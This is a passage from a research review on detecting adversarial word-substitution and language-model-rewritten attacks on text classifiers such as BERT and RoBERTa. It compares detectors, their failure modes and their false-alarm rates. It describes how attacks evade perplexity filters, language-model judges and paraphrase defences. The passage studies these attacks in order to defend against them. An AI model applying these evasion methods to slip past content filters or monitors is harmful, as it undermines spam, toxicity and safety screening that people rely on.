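Words the attack didn't change also matter more in the attacked copy. Removing "absolutely" lowers the lead by 3.23 there, compared with 0.03 in the clean review. A detector might therefore flag the attack without finding the replaced words.

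The example supports the claim about a few words better than the claim about the boundary. With two labels, the attacked review's lead of 4.02 corresponds to a confidence of 98%, compared with 99.9% for the clean review. The attacked review is closer to the boundary than the clean one, but still not close to it.

The WDR detector works in three steps:

1. It removes each word in turn and calculates the word's score.
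2. It sorts the scores and adds zeros at the end, so that every text yields a list of the same length.
3. A second classifier, made up of 29 small decision trees, labels the list as clean or adversarial.

Mosca and colleagues trained the trees on 3,000 IMDb reviews, half of them attacked by PWWS. The attacks targeted DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They then applied the detector without retraining to other attacks, datasets and classifiers. The table shows results for DistilBERT, including some for Rotten Tomatoes, a dataset of short film reviews.

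| Dataset and attack | F1 | Adversarial texts caught | Clean texts flagged (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb, PWWS | 92.1% | 94.2% | 10% |
| IMDb, TextFooler | 94.2% | 97.3% | 9% |
| IMDb, BAE | 88.0% | 96.3% | 20% |
| AG News, PWWS | 93.1% | 96.1% | 10% |
| AG News, BAE | 81.0% | 95.4% | 33% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, PWWS | 74.1% | 85.1% | 36% |
| Rotten Tomatoes, BAE | 68.5% | 82.2% | 44% |

The paper does not give the share of clean texts flagged, shown in the last column. That share can be calculated from the paper's F1, which appears to be the average of one F1 for adversarial texts and another for clean ones.

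The detector transfers well between the two longer datasets. When Mosca and colleagues trained it on AG News and tested it on IMDb, it reached an F1 of 91.4%. It also detects BAE's adversarial texts far better than FGWS, which checks whether the classifier's confidence drops when rare words are replaced and detected only 50% of BAE's IMDb texts.

Short clean reviews are harder to distinguish from adversarial ones. Mosca and colleagues explain that a short clean text may contain a few words that are very relevant to the prediction, "just like adversarial replacements". If "dull" is the only negative word in a ten-word review, removing it may well change the label.

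On AG News, the detector seems to flag about three times as many clean texts in the BAE test as in the PWWS test, although the detector, classifier and dataset are the same. This is probably because the clean texts differ, as Mosca and colleagues appear to pair each adversarial text with its own original. BAE rarely succeeds on AG News, so the classifier's predictions for the originals in its test were probably unstable before the attack. If so, instability depends partly on which texts an attack succeeds on, as well as on how the attack changes them.

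A later test supports the same conclusion, but only tentatively, because the attacked classifier was BERT instead of DistilBERT. *RTD-Guard* reports that WDR detected 91.4% of the adversarial texts that BAE made from AG News, at a 10% false positive rate. The test used Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, which draws its clean texts separately from the attacked ones.

Mosca and colleagues also found that the first three scores in the sorted list influenced the decision trees most, and that negative values made the trees more likely to classify a text as adversarial. One would expect this if the detector works by finding a few words whose removal changes the label.

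### Masking the most influential words

GradMask, a detector that Moon, Joty and Chi published in 2022, tests only the words that seem most influential, whereas WDR tests every word. It finds these words using the gradient, which measures how strongly the classifier's output responds to a small change in each word's vector. GradMask then masks the words with the largest gradients and checks how far the classifier's confidence shifts. Calculating gradients requires access to the classifier's internals.

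In the tests that *RTD-Guard* reports, GradMask worked best with one masked token against TextFooler, PWWS and BAE, and with two against TF-adjusted. Its AUC ranged from 93.7% to 98.2% across the three datasets, all of which contain fairly long texts. Masking one token can be enough to detect an adversarial text, which is strong evidence that many such texts depend on very few words.

*RTD-Guard* argues that this approach has an inherent risk of false alarms. The most influential words in an adversarial text tend to be the substitutes, but in a clean text they are the words that carry the meaning, such as the adjectives in a review. Masking the three most influential words of "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" might leave "a and romantic comedy". A classifier could reasonably label that differently, and the detector would then flag the clean review as adversarial.

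RTD-Guard avoids this by masking the words that fit their context worst. When the researchers tested the argument by masking more words, GradMask's F1 fell, mainly because it flagged more clean texts, while RTD-Guard's F1 stayed level or improved. This difference matters when an attack spreads its effect over many words, because a detector may then have to mask several of them.

The same paper also argues, less convincingly, that influence is a poor guide for a defender. The attacker ranked words by their effect on the correct label, while the defender knows only the wrong one, and according to the paper this mismatch "severely degrades" detection. But GradMask's high AUCs with one or two masks show that the ranking usually still finds something important. In Mosca and colleagues' example, too, the two substitutes had the largest effects of the words listed, even though the score was calculated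 from the wrong label.

### Voting across edited copies

A detector can also change words at random and check whether the classifier's label stays the same. Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, first tested random masking with a CNN classifier on 1,000 AG News items and the versions TextFooler had attacked. When they masked 40% of the words, the CNN still labelled more than 90% of the clean items correctly, and about half of the attacked items returned to their correct label.

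Wang and colleagues suggest that the substitutes in an attack work together, so removing some weakens the rest. If an attack depends on a single substitute, masking 40% of the words at random hides it 40% of the time. If it needs two substitutes together, the chance of hiding at least one is 1 − 0.6² = 64%. Random masking is therefore more likely to break attacks that need several words together, provided that enough evidence for the correct label remains.

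Random synonyms worked better than masks, because they preserve more of the meaning. The detector, randomized substitution and vote (RS&V), uses them as follows:

1. It sets aside the most common 2% or so of words, such as "the", and leaves them unchanged.
2. It makes 25 copies of the text. In each copy it replaces a random 60% of the words, or 80% for IMDb, with synonyms from WordNet or with words that have nearby vectors.
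3. It runs the classifier on all the copies and adds up the logits for each label.
4. It flags the text if the label with the highest total differs from the label of the unedited text.

One attacked AG News item concerned a security flaw in web browsers. The CNN assigned the original to science and technology with 99.0% confidence and the attacked version to world news with 54.2%. RS&V's copies were clumsy, and one replaced "puts" with "blue" to describe a flaw that "blue users at risk". The CNN's combined predictions for the copies still favoured science and technology.

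Wang and colleagues tested five attacks on a CNN, BERT and RoBERTa, using AG News, IMDb and Yahoo Answers, a dataset of questions in ten topics. RS&V's average F1 over the attacks ranged from 89.8% to 96.5% and was higher than FGWS's for every combination of classifier and dataset. Zhang and colleagues argue that the synonyms and special markers used by detectors of this type do not always turn an adversarial text back into normal language, so MLMD has a language model fill the gaps. RS&V's results suggest that the edits need not be very natural if there are enough of them.

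Accuracy on clean texts changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. The largest change was an improvement, from 74.7% to 76.0% for RoBERTa on Yahoo Answers, so the vote must have corrected more mistakes than it introduced. The difference is small, but it raises the possibility that wrong labels tend to be unstable even when no attacker has caused them.

VoteTRANS, a detector from 2023, also compares the labels of edited copies. According to *RTD-Guard*, it replaces words with synonyms and counts only the labels, so it needs no confidence scores. *RTD-Guard* left VoteTRANS out of its comparison of detection rates because VoteTRANS requires so many queries.

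### Attacks that keep going

The attacks in all these tests stop early, which makes it hard to separate the two claims in the hypothesis. Yin, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ADDMU*, therefore changed the stopping rule. Their attacks continue until

*f*(*x′*) ≠ *y* and confidence in *f*(*x′*) given *x′* ≥ ε.

They call the results far-boundary examples. They set ε to 0.9 for SST-2, AG News and Yelp, and to 0.7 for SNLI, where the classifier decides how two sentences are related. With these values, the classifier is on average about as confident on adversarial texts as on clean ones.

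Their examples show that changing one more word, or a different word, can make the classifier much more confident in the wrong label. In a text about American football, replacing "rock" with "trembles" made the classifier choose the wrong label with 57% confidence. Also replacing "still" with "again" raised the confidence to 95%. In a news item about the "Video Game Awards", changing "Video" to "tv" produced the wrong label with 57% confidence, while changing "Game" to "play" instead produced it with 90% confidence.

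Under the new rule, TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 fell from 95.1% to 94.8%, and its average number of queries rose from 95 to 108. BAE's success rate on AG News fell more, from 14.3% to 9.7%. On a scale from 1 to 5, human judges rated how well the altered texts kept their meaning. The average for SST-2 was 3.96 when attacks stopped at once and 3.90 when they continued.

Yin and colleagues first examined RDE, the density detector of Yoo and colleagues. Among ordinary adversarial texts, RDE mostly caught those with a small gap between the two most likely labels and missed those with a large one. The classifier's confidence alone detected ordinary attacks better than RDE in most comparisons. RDE's density estimate therefore seems to capture much the same information as the classifier's uncertainty.

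### Two further kinds of uncertainty

Yin and colleagues' detector, ADDMU, looks for uncertainty that remains when the classifier reports high confidence. It combines two scores.

The first, data uncertainty, measures what happens when words disappear at random. For most tasks ADDMU makes 100 copies of a text, with between 10% and 40% of the words masked. If *c* is the label of the full text, then

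data uncertainty = average over the copies of (1 − confidence in *c* given the copy).

ADDMU measures the second, model uncertainty, by disturbing the classifier instead of the text. It runs the text through the classifier ten times, each time switching off a random fifth of the numbers in the classifier's internal layers. Model uncertainty is the variance of each label's confidence across the runs, averaged over the labels.

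For each score, ADDMU calculates the share of clean texts that score at least as high, then multiplies the two shares. If 5% of clean texts have equal or greater model uncertainty and 10% have equal or greater data uncertainty, the product is 0.005. A smaller product means the text is more suspicious. ADDMU does not train on adversarial texts, but Yin and colleagues chose its settings using 100 attacked texts per dataset.

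The next table averages the true positive rates that the paper reports for BERT at a 10% false positive rate. It covers TextFooler, BAE and two attacks that mainly misspell words. The single texts come from SST-2, AG News and Yelp, and the sentence pairs come from SNLI.

| Detection score | Single texts, attack stops at once | Single texts, attack continues | Sentence pairs, attack stops at once | Sentence pairs, attack continues |
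|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 40% | 46% | 44% | 39% |
| Classifier's confidence | 73% | 55% | 47% | 23% |
| RDE | 70% | 47% | 44% | 39% |
| Data uncertainty | 77% | 72% | 49% | 27% |
| Model uncertainty | 69% | 71% | 58% | 54% |
| ADDMU | 78% | 72% | 60% | 46% |

Differences of a few points mean little, because the two stopping rules did not produce adversarial versions of exactly the same texts and some samples are small. For example, one attack yielded only 90 far-boundary examples on SST-2.

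Confidence and RDE become much less useful on single texts when the attack continues. RDE still did better than random guessing against TextFooler on SST-2, with an F1 of 45.0% and an AUC of 81.5%. It had to keep its false positives to 10%, and flagging texts at random at that rate gives an F1 of only 17%. Yin and colleagues overstate the failure when they describe RDE as worse than random guessing because its F1 fell below 50% in several tests, including this one. A detector gets an F1 of 50% by flagging half of all texts at random, which the 10% limit did not allow.

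Perplexity worked slightly better on single texts, probably because attacks that continue tend to replace more words or choose stranger ones. FGWS was nearly as effective against TextFooler, catching 61.8% of the far-boundary SST-2 texts compared with 62.9% of the ordinary ones. Neither score depends on the text's distance from the boundary the way confidence does.

### Stopping early or being wrong?

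Data uncertainty is the most direct test of the hypothesis because it measures the predicted reaction to missing words. On single texts it fell by only 5 points on average, compared with 18 for confidence. If early stopping were the whole explanation, data uncertainty should have fallen as much as confidence. The classifier therefore reacts to missing words in many adversarial texts, even when it is at least 90% confident in the wrong label.

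Random masking can also improve another detector, RDE. Yin and colleagues averaged RDE's score over masked copies of each text. Against TextFooler attacks that continued past the classifier's decision boundary, this raised the true positive rate from 31.5% to 61.5% on Yelp and from 71.9% to 90.8% on AG News, but by only about 5 points on SST-2.

On the sentence pairs, however, data uncertainty caught only about half as many of the far-boundary texts as of the ordinary ones. The way ADDMU masks words may partly explain this. The attacks altered only the second sentence, which has about eight words on average, and each copy had only 10% of its words masked, so any given substitute was missing from about one copy in ten. Hiding almost any word may change the label of a text near the boundary, but when a text is farther away, only the copies without a crucial substitute show much effect, and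 here there were few of them. Yin and colleagues suggest that the task needs a more sophisticated way of editing the text.

Results for RoBERTa are mixed. When TextFooler continued past the boundary on AG News, the true positive rate of confidence fell from 93.5% to 30.5%, while that of data uncertainty fell only from 95.9% to 88.4%. But on SST-2, both fell by about 15 points. Model uncertainty was also less steady than with BERT, falling from 98.7% to 77.4% on AG News. Yin and colleagues averaged model uncertainty over ten lightly masked copies for BERT but not for RoBERTa, so the masking may explain some of the steadiness of model uncertainty with BERT.

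The far-boundary examples are also closer to the boundary than the name suggests. With two labels, a confidence of 90% means a lead of 2.2 between the logits, while the clean review in Mosca and colleagues' example had a lead of 6.89. Confidence still caught 31.2% of TextFooler's far-boundary SST-2 texts at a 10% false positive rate, so those texts cannot have the same range of confidence as clean ones. A stricter test would match adversarial and clean texts by their logits and then compare how they react to masking. Yin and colleagues did not test WDR, GradMask or RS&V either, so the performance of those detectors has to be inferred from random masking.

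Stopping early therefore explains much of why confidence and density can be used to detect adversarial texts, but only part of why the classifier reacts differently when their words are changed. The rest of that reaction seems to occur because the wrong label depends on a few substituted words, while most of the text still supports the correct label. This dependence is closer to what makes a text adversarial, though an attack that spread its influence over many words might avoid it. Mosca and colleagues warn that detectors like theirs could inspire such attacks.

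The texts that ADDMU missed offer some support for this view. Yin and colleagues asked people to relabel attacked reviews without relying on the original label. Among BAE's SST-2 texts, the judges found that the sentiment had changed in 60% of those that ADDMU missed and 14% of those that it caught. In one missed text, "a bright sheen" had become "a bad sheen", so the classifier's new label was correct and the text was not strictly adversarial. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, for TextFooler and on Yelp. Edited texts seem to be more stable when their new label is correct.

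## Do the differences come from being adversarial or from the way the attacks work?

Nearly all the adversarial texts in these experiments came from a few public programs that work in similar ways, such as by swapping one word at a time and stopping as soon as the label changes. A detector could score well by recognizing the patterns these methods leave in the text, and then miss adversarial text made another way.

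If a difference comes from being adversarial, it should appear in any text that fools the classifier, whether a person or a program wrote it, and should be weak in altered texts that fail to fool it. If it comes from the way attack programs work, it should vary between programs and shrink when people write the texts by hand.

### How much each detector depends on the attack

*RTD-Guard* compares seven detectors on AG News, with BERT as the victim classifier. These are their AUCs:

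| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adjusted | Best minus worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 perplexity | 88.6% | 86.9% | 66.3% | 65.9% | 22.7 points |
| FGWS | 84.2% | 91.0% | 71.6% | 72.9% | 19.4 points |
| Plain Gaussian | 93.5% | 91.8% | 91.2% | 90.8% | 2.7 points |
| GradMask | 96.4% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 93.7% | 2.7 points |
| RDE | 97.1% | 95.6% | 95.3% | 95.4% | 1.8 points |
| WDR | 97.2% | 96.9% | 95.8% | 96.3% | 1.4 points |
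| RTD-Guard | 98.4% | 98.3% | 97.8% | 97.5% | 0.9 points |

How well perplexity and FGWS detect adversarial text depends heavily on the attack, while the performance of detectors that use the classifier's representations or its reaction to missing words varies little. Results are much the same on IMDb and Yelp, where FGWS's AUC varies by about 20 points across attacks and RDE's varies by at most 3.5.

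The steadier detectors' miss rates vary more between attacks than their AUCs suggest. On Yelp, at a 10% false positive rate, RDE missed 4.2% of TextFooler's texts but 16.2% of PWWS's. RTD-Guard missed 0.9% of TextFooler's and 2.4% of PWWS's.

Consistent results across the four attacks also can't settle the question, because the attacks are too similar. TF-adjusted is TextFooler with stricter limits, and all four attacks replace single words and stop early. RTD-Guard looks for replaced words, so it relies on a feature the attacks share. RDE lost much of its accuracy on single texts when attacks continued past the decision boundary, so it seems to rely partly on early stopping. The paper calls RTD-Guard's design "attack-agnostic", but the comparison supports that claim only for attacks that replace words.

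### Rare words and words from the wrong class

Rare words alone don't make a text adversarial. Replacing words with random synonyms lowered word frequency more than the published attacks did, but rarely fooled RoBERTa. The drop in frequency therefore comes mainly from how programs pick synonyms.

An attack can also succeed without rare words. For four attacks on BERT, Hauser and colleagues counted how often the original words and their replacements occur in the training data. They also recorded how often each was more common in the correct class than in any other, as a share of all words in the class.

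| Dataset and attack | Replaced words, median occurrences | Substitutes, median occurrences | Replaced words most typical of the correct class | Substitutes most typical of the correct class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | 736 | 18 | 67% | 25% |
| AG News, PWWS | 889 | 24 | 60% | 16% |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | 585 | 344 | 66% | 23% |
| AG News, BAE | 617 | 4 | 53% | 9% |
| Yelp, TextFooler | 4,240 | 19 | 73% | 45% |
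| Yelp, PWWS | 5,715 | 13 | 75% | 34% |
| Yelp, BERT-Attack | 4,521 | 3,398 | 75% | 36% |
| Yelp, BAE | 4,601 | 44 | 76% | 42% |

BERT-Attack fooled the classifier on 79% of AG News items and 93% of Yelp reviews with substitutes that were nearly as common as the words they replaced. Hauser and colleagues suggest that its loose limits let it find more effective words, while stricter attacks are confined to similar words and end up using ones that are rare in the classifier's training data. BAE also takes its substitutes from a masked language model, but it requires the changed sentence to stay very similar to the original, and its substitutes are rare. Attacks that both use a masked language model can therefore produce substitutes with very different word frequencies, depending on their settings.

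The class columns point to a difference more closely related to fooling the classifier. On Yelp, which has two classes, about 64% of BERT-Attack's substitutes were more typical of the wrong class. Hauser and colleagues remark that nobody would be surprised by such an attack's success if the classifier merely counted words. The figures for the other attacks are harder to interpret, because a word that occurs only a few times can appear more often in one class by chance.

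The counts also cast doubt on a common explanation, given in *RTD-Guard*, that FGWS does badly against BAE because BAE does not depend on rare words. BAE's substitutes on AG News are the rarest in the table, with a median of only four occurrences. A more likely explanation is that BAE's substitutes fit the sentence but often mean something else, so looking up their synonyms, as FGWS does, seldom leads back to the original word. If so, FGWS depends on the attack choosing words that are both rare and true synonyms of the originals.

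### Do the attacked texts keep their meaning?

Some of the differences might come from damage to the text. If an attack turns a review into nonsense, a detector can find the nonsense without learning anything about how adversarial texts fool classifiers.

Hauser and colleagues tested this on Amazon's Mechanical Turk crowdsourcing site. For each attack, they collected 100 pairs of original and replacement words and another 100 pairs shown within an 11-word passage. Ten workers rated each word pair from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree) on whether the swap preserved the meaning, and the researchers averaged the scores. They added pairs with obvious answers, such as "sofa" and "couch", to catch careless workers. In a trial run, many workers accepted opposites such as "good" and "bad", so the researchers rewrote the instructions to stress that fitting the sentence was not enough.

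They counted a swap as valid if its average score was above 5 ("somewhat agree"), and an attack as valid if all its swaps were valid. The scores below are for swaps shown in context.

| Attack | Average score | Valid swaps | Estimated share of valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | just under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

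The last column comes from a calculation, since the workers never judged a whole attacked text. If *q* is the share of valid swaps and *p*(*i*) is the share of successful attacks that change *i* words, then

share of valid attacks ≈ *p*(1) × *q* + *p*(2) × *q*² + *p*(3) × *q*³ + …

For TextFooler, *q* is 0.24, so an attack has a 24% chance of being valid with one swap, 5.8% with two and 1.4% with three. Most attacks change several words, which brings the average down to about 4%.

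A larger set of TextFooler attacks, which the researchers made for another experiment, allows a rough check. Only 11% of the attacked AG News items differed from the original by one or two words. Even if all of these had only one word swapped, the formula would give at most 0.11 × 0.24 + 0.89 × 0.014, or 3.9%. On Yelp, where 26% differed by one or two words, the limit is 7.3%.

The formula assumes that the swaps in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they are not, but argue that the formula probably overestimates how many texts are valid, since readers are less likely to accept several changes than one. But valid swaps could also cluster, because some texts have many words with close synonyms and others have few. If valid swaps always occurred together, 24% of texts with two swaps would be valid instead of 5.8%. The conclusion that 96% to 99% of the attacks are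 invalid is therefore less certain than the narrow range suggests. The ratings of single swaps don't depend on this assumption, and they are low for all four attacks.

A change of meaning doesn't always change the correct label. Calling a café a restaurant in a review changes the meaning slightly, but the review is just as favourable. Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) tested directly whether attacks change the label, using *TCAB*, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks on BERT, RoBERTa and a similar model, XLNet. Five crowd workers rated each of 5,581 attacked texts for sentiment or toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5, without seeing the original. The researchers then checked whether the median rating was on the same side of the scale as the original label.

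The original label was still correct for 67.6% of the texts overall, but for only 48% to 52% in the three sentiment datasets, compared with about 81% in the three datasets of abusive comments. In one sentiment example, an attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", so the classifier's new label, positive, was correct. Abuse may be harder to remove by accident because a hostile comment often has several offensive words.

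These figures probably exaggerate the damage a little, because workers wouldn't agree with every original label even on clean texts, and a positive or negative text counted as having lost its label if its median rating was neutral. Even so, a large share of the sentiment texts that researchers call adversarial do not meet the definition, and detection rates on them partly measure how well a detector finds damaged or reversed texts.

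ADDMU tended to miss texts whose sentiment had really changed, so removing them would probably improve its detection rate. Detection by perplexity would more likely do worse without them, because word swaps that ruin a sentence also tend to make it less fluent.

### Stricter limits on the attacks

Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to the point where human judges agreed, on average, that the meaning survived. Hauser and colleagues object that this discards many swaps that their own workers accepted at lower similarity scores. They also point out that the earlier work examined only one attack on BERT.

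Hauser and colleagues found that much of TextFooler's success comes from an implementation detail. After each swap, the program compares the sentence with the previous version instead of the original, so the text can drift far from the original in small steps. When they made it compare with the original under the same limits, its success rate fell from 85% to 25% on AG News and from 90% to 49% on Yelp. Raising the minimum similarity to 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences reduced the rate to 8% on AG News and 11% on Yelp.

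A small choice in the software can therefore determine which texts enter a study of detection. The strict attacks are also harder to detect with some methods. Perplexity detects TF-adjusted much less well than TextFooler, but the AUC of RDE and RTD-Guard drops by less than two points, so what they measure does not seem to depend on careless word swaps.

### Adversarial texts that people wrote

People can also search for words that fool a classifier, without a synonym list or a fixed procedure. Mozes and colleagues analysed 170 IMDb reviews that 43 crowd workers had altered word by word to fool a RoBERTa classifier. The workers could see which words most influenced the prediction. For comparison, four programs attacked the same classifier. The analysis includes both successful and failed attempts, but only those that separate judges said kept the original sentiment.

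| Who chose the words | Drop in log frequency | Cohen's *d* | Distance between old and new word | Substitutes that express sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 21% |
| Genetic attack | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 14% |
| BAE | 2.0 | 0.5 | 0.69 | 4% |
| SememePSO | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.66 | 21% |
| TextFooler | 2.5 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 14% |

The distance is between word vectors adjusted to bring synonyms together, so a smaller distance means a closer synonym. People chose closer synonyms than every program except the genetic attack, which uses vectors of this kind to choose its words. Mozes and colleagues suggest that people draw on their own vocabulary and can pick a word that suits the context.

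The human texts have by far the smallest drop in word frequency, and when people succeeded in changing the label, *d* was only 0.1. If log frequencies followed bell curves, a random substitute from these texts would be rarer than a random replaced word about 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. For TextFooler, it would be rarer about 71% of the time.

The most likely reason the programs' substitutes were so much rarer is the way the programs find words. A change in sentiment can't explain the difference, because all the texts in the comparison kept their sentiment.

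Even the position of the changes depends on the method. People, TextFooler and SememePSO tended to change words near the beginning and end of a review, while BAE and the genetic attack spread their changes evenly.

This is strong evidence against treating rare words as a general sign of adversarial text, but it comes from a small sample of one kind of writing. Mozes and colleagues analyzed the words in the texts but did not run detectors on them. FGWS would probably catch fewer of these human-written texts than of TextFooler's. RDE and WDR might do better, since a person's changes, like TextFooler's, have to move the text across the decision boundary.

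### Can a classifier tell which program made a text?

If attack programs leave distinctive patterns in the text they produce, it should be possible to infer something about a program from its output. Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2021), in *What Models Know About Their Attackers*, trained simple classifiers to infer three properties of eleven attacks. The classifiers were 74% accurate at detecting whether an attack used information from inside the victim model, 75% at detecting whether it changed words or characters, and 78% at detecting whether it had rules to keep the text coherent, compared with 50% for guessing.

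These results may partly come from classifiers recognizing individual attack programs. Only two of the eleven attacks, HotFlip and TextBugger, counted as having inside information about the model, so a classifier that recognized those two would appear to have inferred whether the attacker had that information.

Xie, Brophy and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers*, turned to naming the program itself, a task they call attack labelling. Their classifiers used three kinds of information besides BERT's representation of the text:

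- surface features, such as word length, capitals and punctuation
- each word's probability under a language model, and the perplexity of the whole text
- the victim classifier's outputs, gradients and internal activity

Asthana and colleagues used the TCAB collection to identify which of eleven attacks, if any, had produced a text. They were right 66.7% of the time on average, compared with 8.3% for guessing. For attacks on RoBERTa, the best accuracy ranged from 57% on Wikipedia comments to 80% on tweets about climate change. Separating attacked from clean text was easier, with an average accuracy of about 92%.

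Each attack program evidently changes text in its own way, although the programs could also have some changes in common. Some of the changes may come from the software used to process the text rather than from the attack method. In one example from the 2021 paper, an attacked tweet also has extra spaces inside a web address and lower-case letters where the original had capitals, which look like by-products of processing. A classifier that learned these by-products would do well in tests but fail against an attacker who used different software.

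The 2022 classifiers often confused the genetic attack with HotFlip. The genetic attack searches by mixing altered copies of a text, while HotFlip uses gradients, but both came from the same toolkit, OpenAttack, so shared processing could explain the confusion. Formatting is unlikely to be the main signal, because surface features added the least, much less than the language model and victim classifier features. Word attacks were generally easier to tell apart than character attacks because of the language model features.

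How well detection transfers depends on what changes between training and testing. When Xie and colleagues tested on attacks against a victim model that was absent from training, detection accuracy was 83% to 91%, compared with 84% to 97% when the model was included. Changing the dataset lowered accuracy far more. In the 2021 paper, a detector that used only BERT's representation of the text was on average 54% to 63% accurate on a new dataset, even though the attacks came from the same collection of programs. The detector had apparently learned how those attacks alter one kind of writing.

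WDR transferred well between datasets in tests by Mosca and colleagues, perhaps because how much the victim model's output changes when words are missing depends less on the dataset's vocabulary.

Xie and colleagues also report that their 2022 detectors generalize to attacks that were missing from the training data. That would suggest that different attacks leave similar traces in text, but the strength of this evidence depends on how much the unseen attacks differ from those in the training data. FasterGenetic, for example, modifies an earlier genetic attack, so a detector trained on one of them has already learned a good deal about the other.

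### Attacks written by language models

Large language models can rewrite a whole message instead of swapping words. In *From Insight to Exploit*, Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025) used them to rewrite spam, hateful posts, toxic comments and fake news to fool GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. These two models from 2024 classified the texts from a written instruction alone. The researchers tested three defences against each of two versions of the rewriting.

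A perplexity filter set to flag 1% of clean texts missed between 77% and 100% of the successful attacks. In 17 of the 20 comparisons it missed at least 94%, which is little better than flagging 1% of texts at random and missing 99%. A version that checked short stretches of text separately missed at least 97.8%. Sultana and colleagues explain that the rewritten texts sound natural, so they have much the same perplexity as clean ones.

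Asking a language model whether a text was an attack did no better. This method missed at least 92% of the rewritten texts, and in some tests it flagged more clean texts than adversarial ones. For one version of the attack on GPT-4o with toxic comments, it flagged 32% of clean texts and 5% of adversarial ones, possibly because rewriting had removed suspicious-looking language.

The third defence paraphrased each text before classifying it. This restored the correct label for 14% to 40% of the spam messages but for no more than 8% of the hateful and toxic texts. Many texts from substitution attacks return to their correct label after a few edits, so the low figures might mean that the misclassification of a rewritten text depends less on particular words. But Sultana and colleagues point out that language models tend to remove hateful content when they paraphrase texts, which would also leave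 them labelled harmless.

The attacks may have had a similar effect. The researchers read the rewritten texts and found that hateful and toxic examples often seemed less aggressive and that spam had often lost its links and phone numbers. Some fake news now included fictional scenarios but still scored high on the language model's similarity check. The correct label of some missed texts may therefore have changed, in which case they are not adversarial in the strict sense.

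Sultana and colleagues did not test FGWS, RDE, WDR or RTD-Guard. *RTD-Guard* leaves out attacks that rewrite sentences, on the grounds that they rarely succeed and preserve meaning poorly. Its discriminator was trained to find isolated replacements in otherwise original text, so it would probably find little in a message written entirely by a language model. Liu and colleagues' neighbour-based detectors did beat FGWS on paraphrases made by translation. That gives some reason to expect representations to remain useful, though these newer attacks, unlike translation, adapt their wording to the classifier.

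### Are the habits worth detecting anyway?

Xie and colleagues and Asthana and colleagues give a practical reply to this objection. They expect many attackers to use whatever is convenient, usually a public program, instead of writing their own. A detector that recognizes the patterns common programs produce would then stop many real attacks, even if it had learned nothing general about adversarial texts.

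Few convenient programs were available when they built their collection. Only eight of TextAttack's 16 attacks and four of OpenAttack's 13 consistently fooled the victim models without crashing.

Knowing which program made an attack could also help a defender in ways that a general detector could not. If many accounts on a social network use the same attack, they may belong to one coordinated campaign. An attack that matches no known program suggests an opponent with more skill or money.

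The reply rests on a guess about how attackers behave, and neither paper measures which tools real attackers use. Spammers, whom both papers cite as the original attackers, were evading filters long before these toolkits existed. People are also efficient without a program. The crowd workers needed about 11 queries per text, while SememePSO needed about 140,000 for each success.

The easiest way to disguise a message may also have changed. In 2022 an attacker could download a substitution attack, but today they can ask a general-purpose language model to rewrite the message. If attackers do choose the easiest method, the patterns most worth detecting will increasingly be those of text written by language models, and detectors that rely on perplexity or rare words are poorly suited to finding them.

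## How far do reported detection rates carry over to practical use?

A detector that recognizes an attack well can still raise mostly false alarms if that attack is rare. Most published detection rates are measured with the detector allowed to flag 10% of clean texts, often on test sets with about as many adversarial texts as clean ones. A company that sorts ordinary reviews or messages would probably see a much smaller proportion of adversarial texts.

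### When attacks are rare

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 incoming texts are adversarial. A detector with a true positive rate of 97% and a false positive rate of 10% flags 97 of them, but it also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean texts. Only 97 of its 1,087 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. If π is the share of texts that are adversarial, the share of correct alarms is

precision = π × true positive rate / (π × true positive rate + (1 − π) × false positive rate).

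The table gives precision for other proportions. Its last column uses 33.6%, the lowest true positive rate that Mozes and colleagues report for FGWS on IMDb under their two stricter limits. That figure is presumably for the 1% limit, since the detection rate falls as the limit tightens.

| Adversarial share of texts | 97% caught, 10% false positives | 97% caught, 1% false positives | 33.6% caught, 1% false positives |
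|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 91% | 99% | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 52% | 92% | 79% |
| 1 in 100 | 9% | 49% | 25% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 9% | 3% |

Catching more attacks barely improves precision at a 10% false positive rate. Against BAE on AG News, *RTD-Guard* reports a true positive rate of 98.1% for its own detector and 89.6% for RDE. If one text in 100 were an attack, their precision would be 9.0% and 8.3%, and a detector that caught every attack would reach only 9.2%. Lowering the false positive rate helps much more, even if the detector then misses many attacks.

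A recent study of a related problem found the same difficulty. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested detectors that look for signs that an attacker has taken control of an AI agent. One had an AUC of 87.9%, but when 2% of cases were attacks, it raised 12.2 false alarms for each correct one, a precision of 7.6%. Precision also depended on which harmless cases were in the test. It rose to 11.7% when the researchers left out "hard negatives", harmless cases that are difficult to tell from attacks, and fell to 3.9% when all the harmless cases were hard negatives.

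Low precision matters less if false alarms do little harm. A company that mines reviews could discard all 1,087 flagged texts in the example above. It would lose a tenth of its clean reviews, but only three of the remaining 8,913 texts would be adversarial, reducing the adversarial share from 1% to 0.03%. A service that blocks private messages, however, could hardly accept ten false alarms for every attack it stops.

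### Stricter limits on false alarms

Yoo and colleagues used a 10% false positive rate throughout, but they wrote that the threshold should depend on the application and that the standard should become stricter as the field develops. Four years later, *RTD-Guard* still reports the true positive rate at a 10% false positive rate, which it calls "a low false-alarm constraint".

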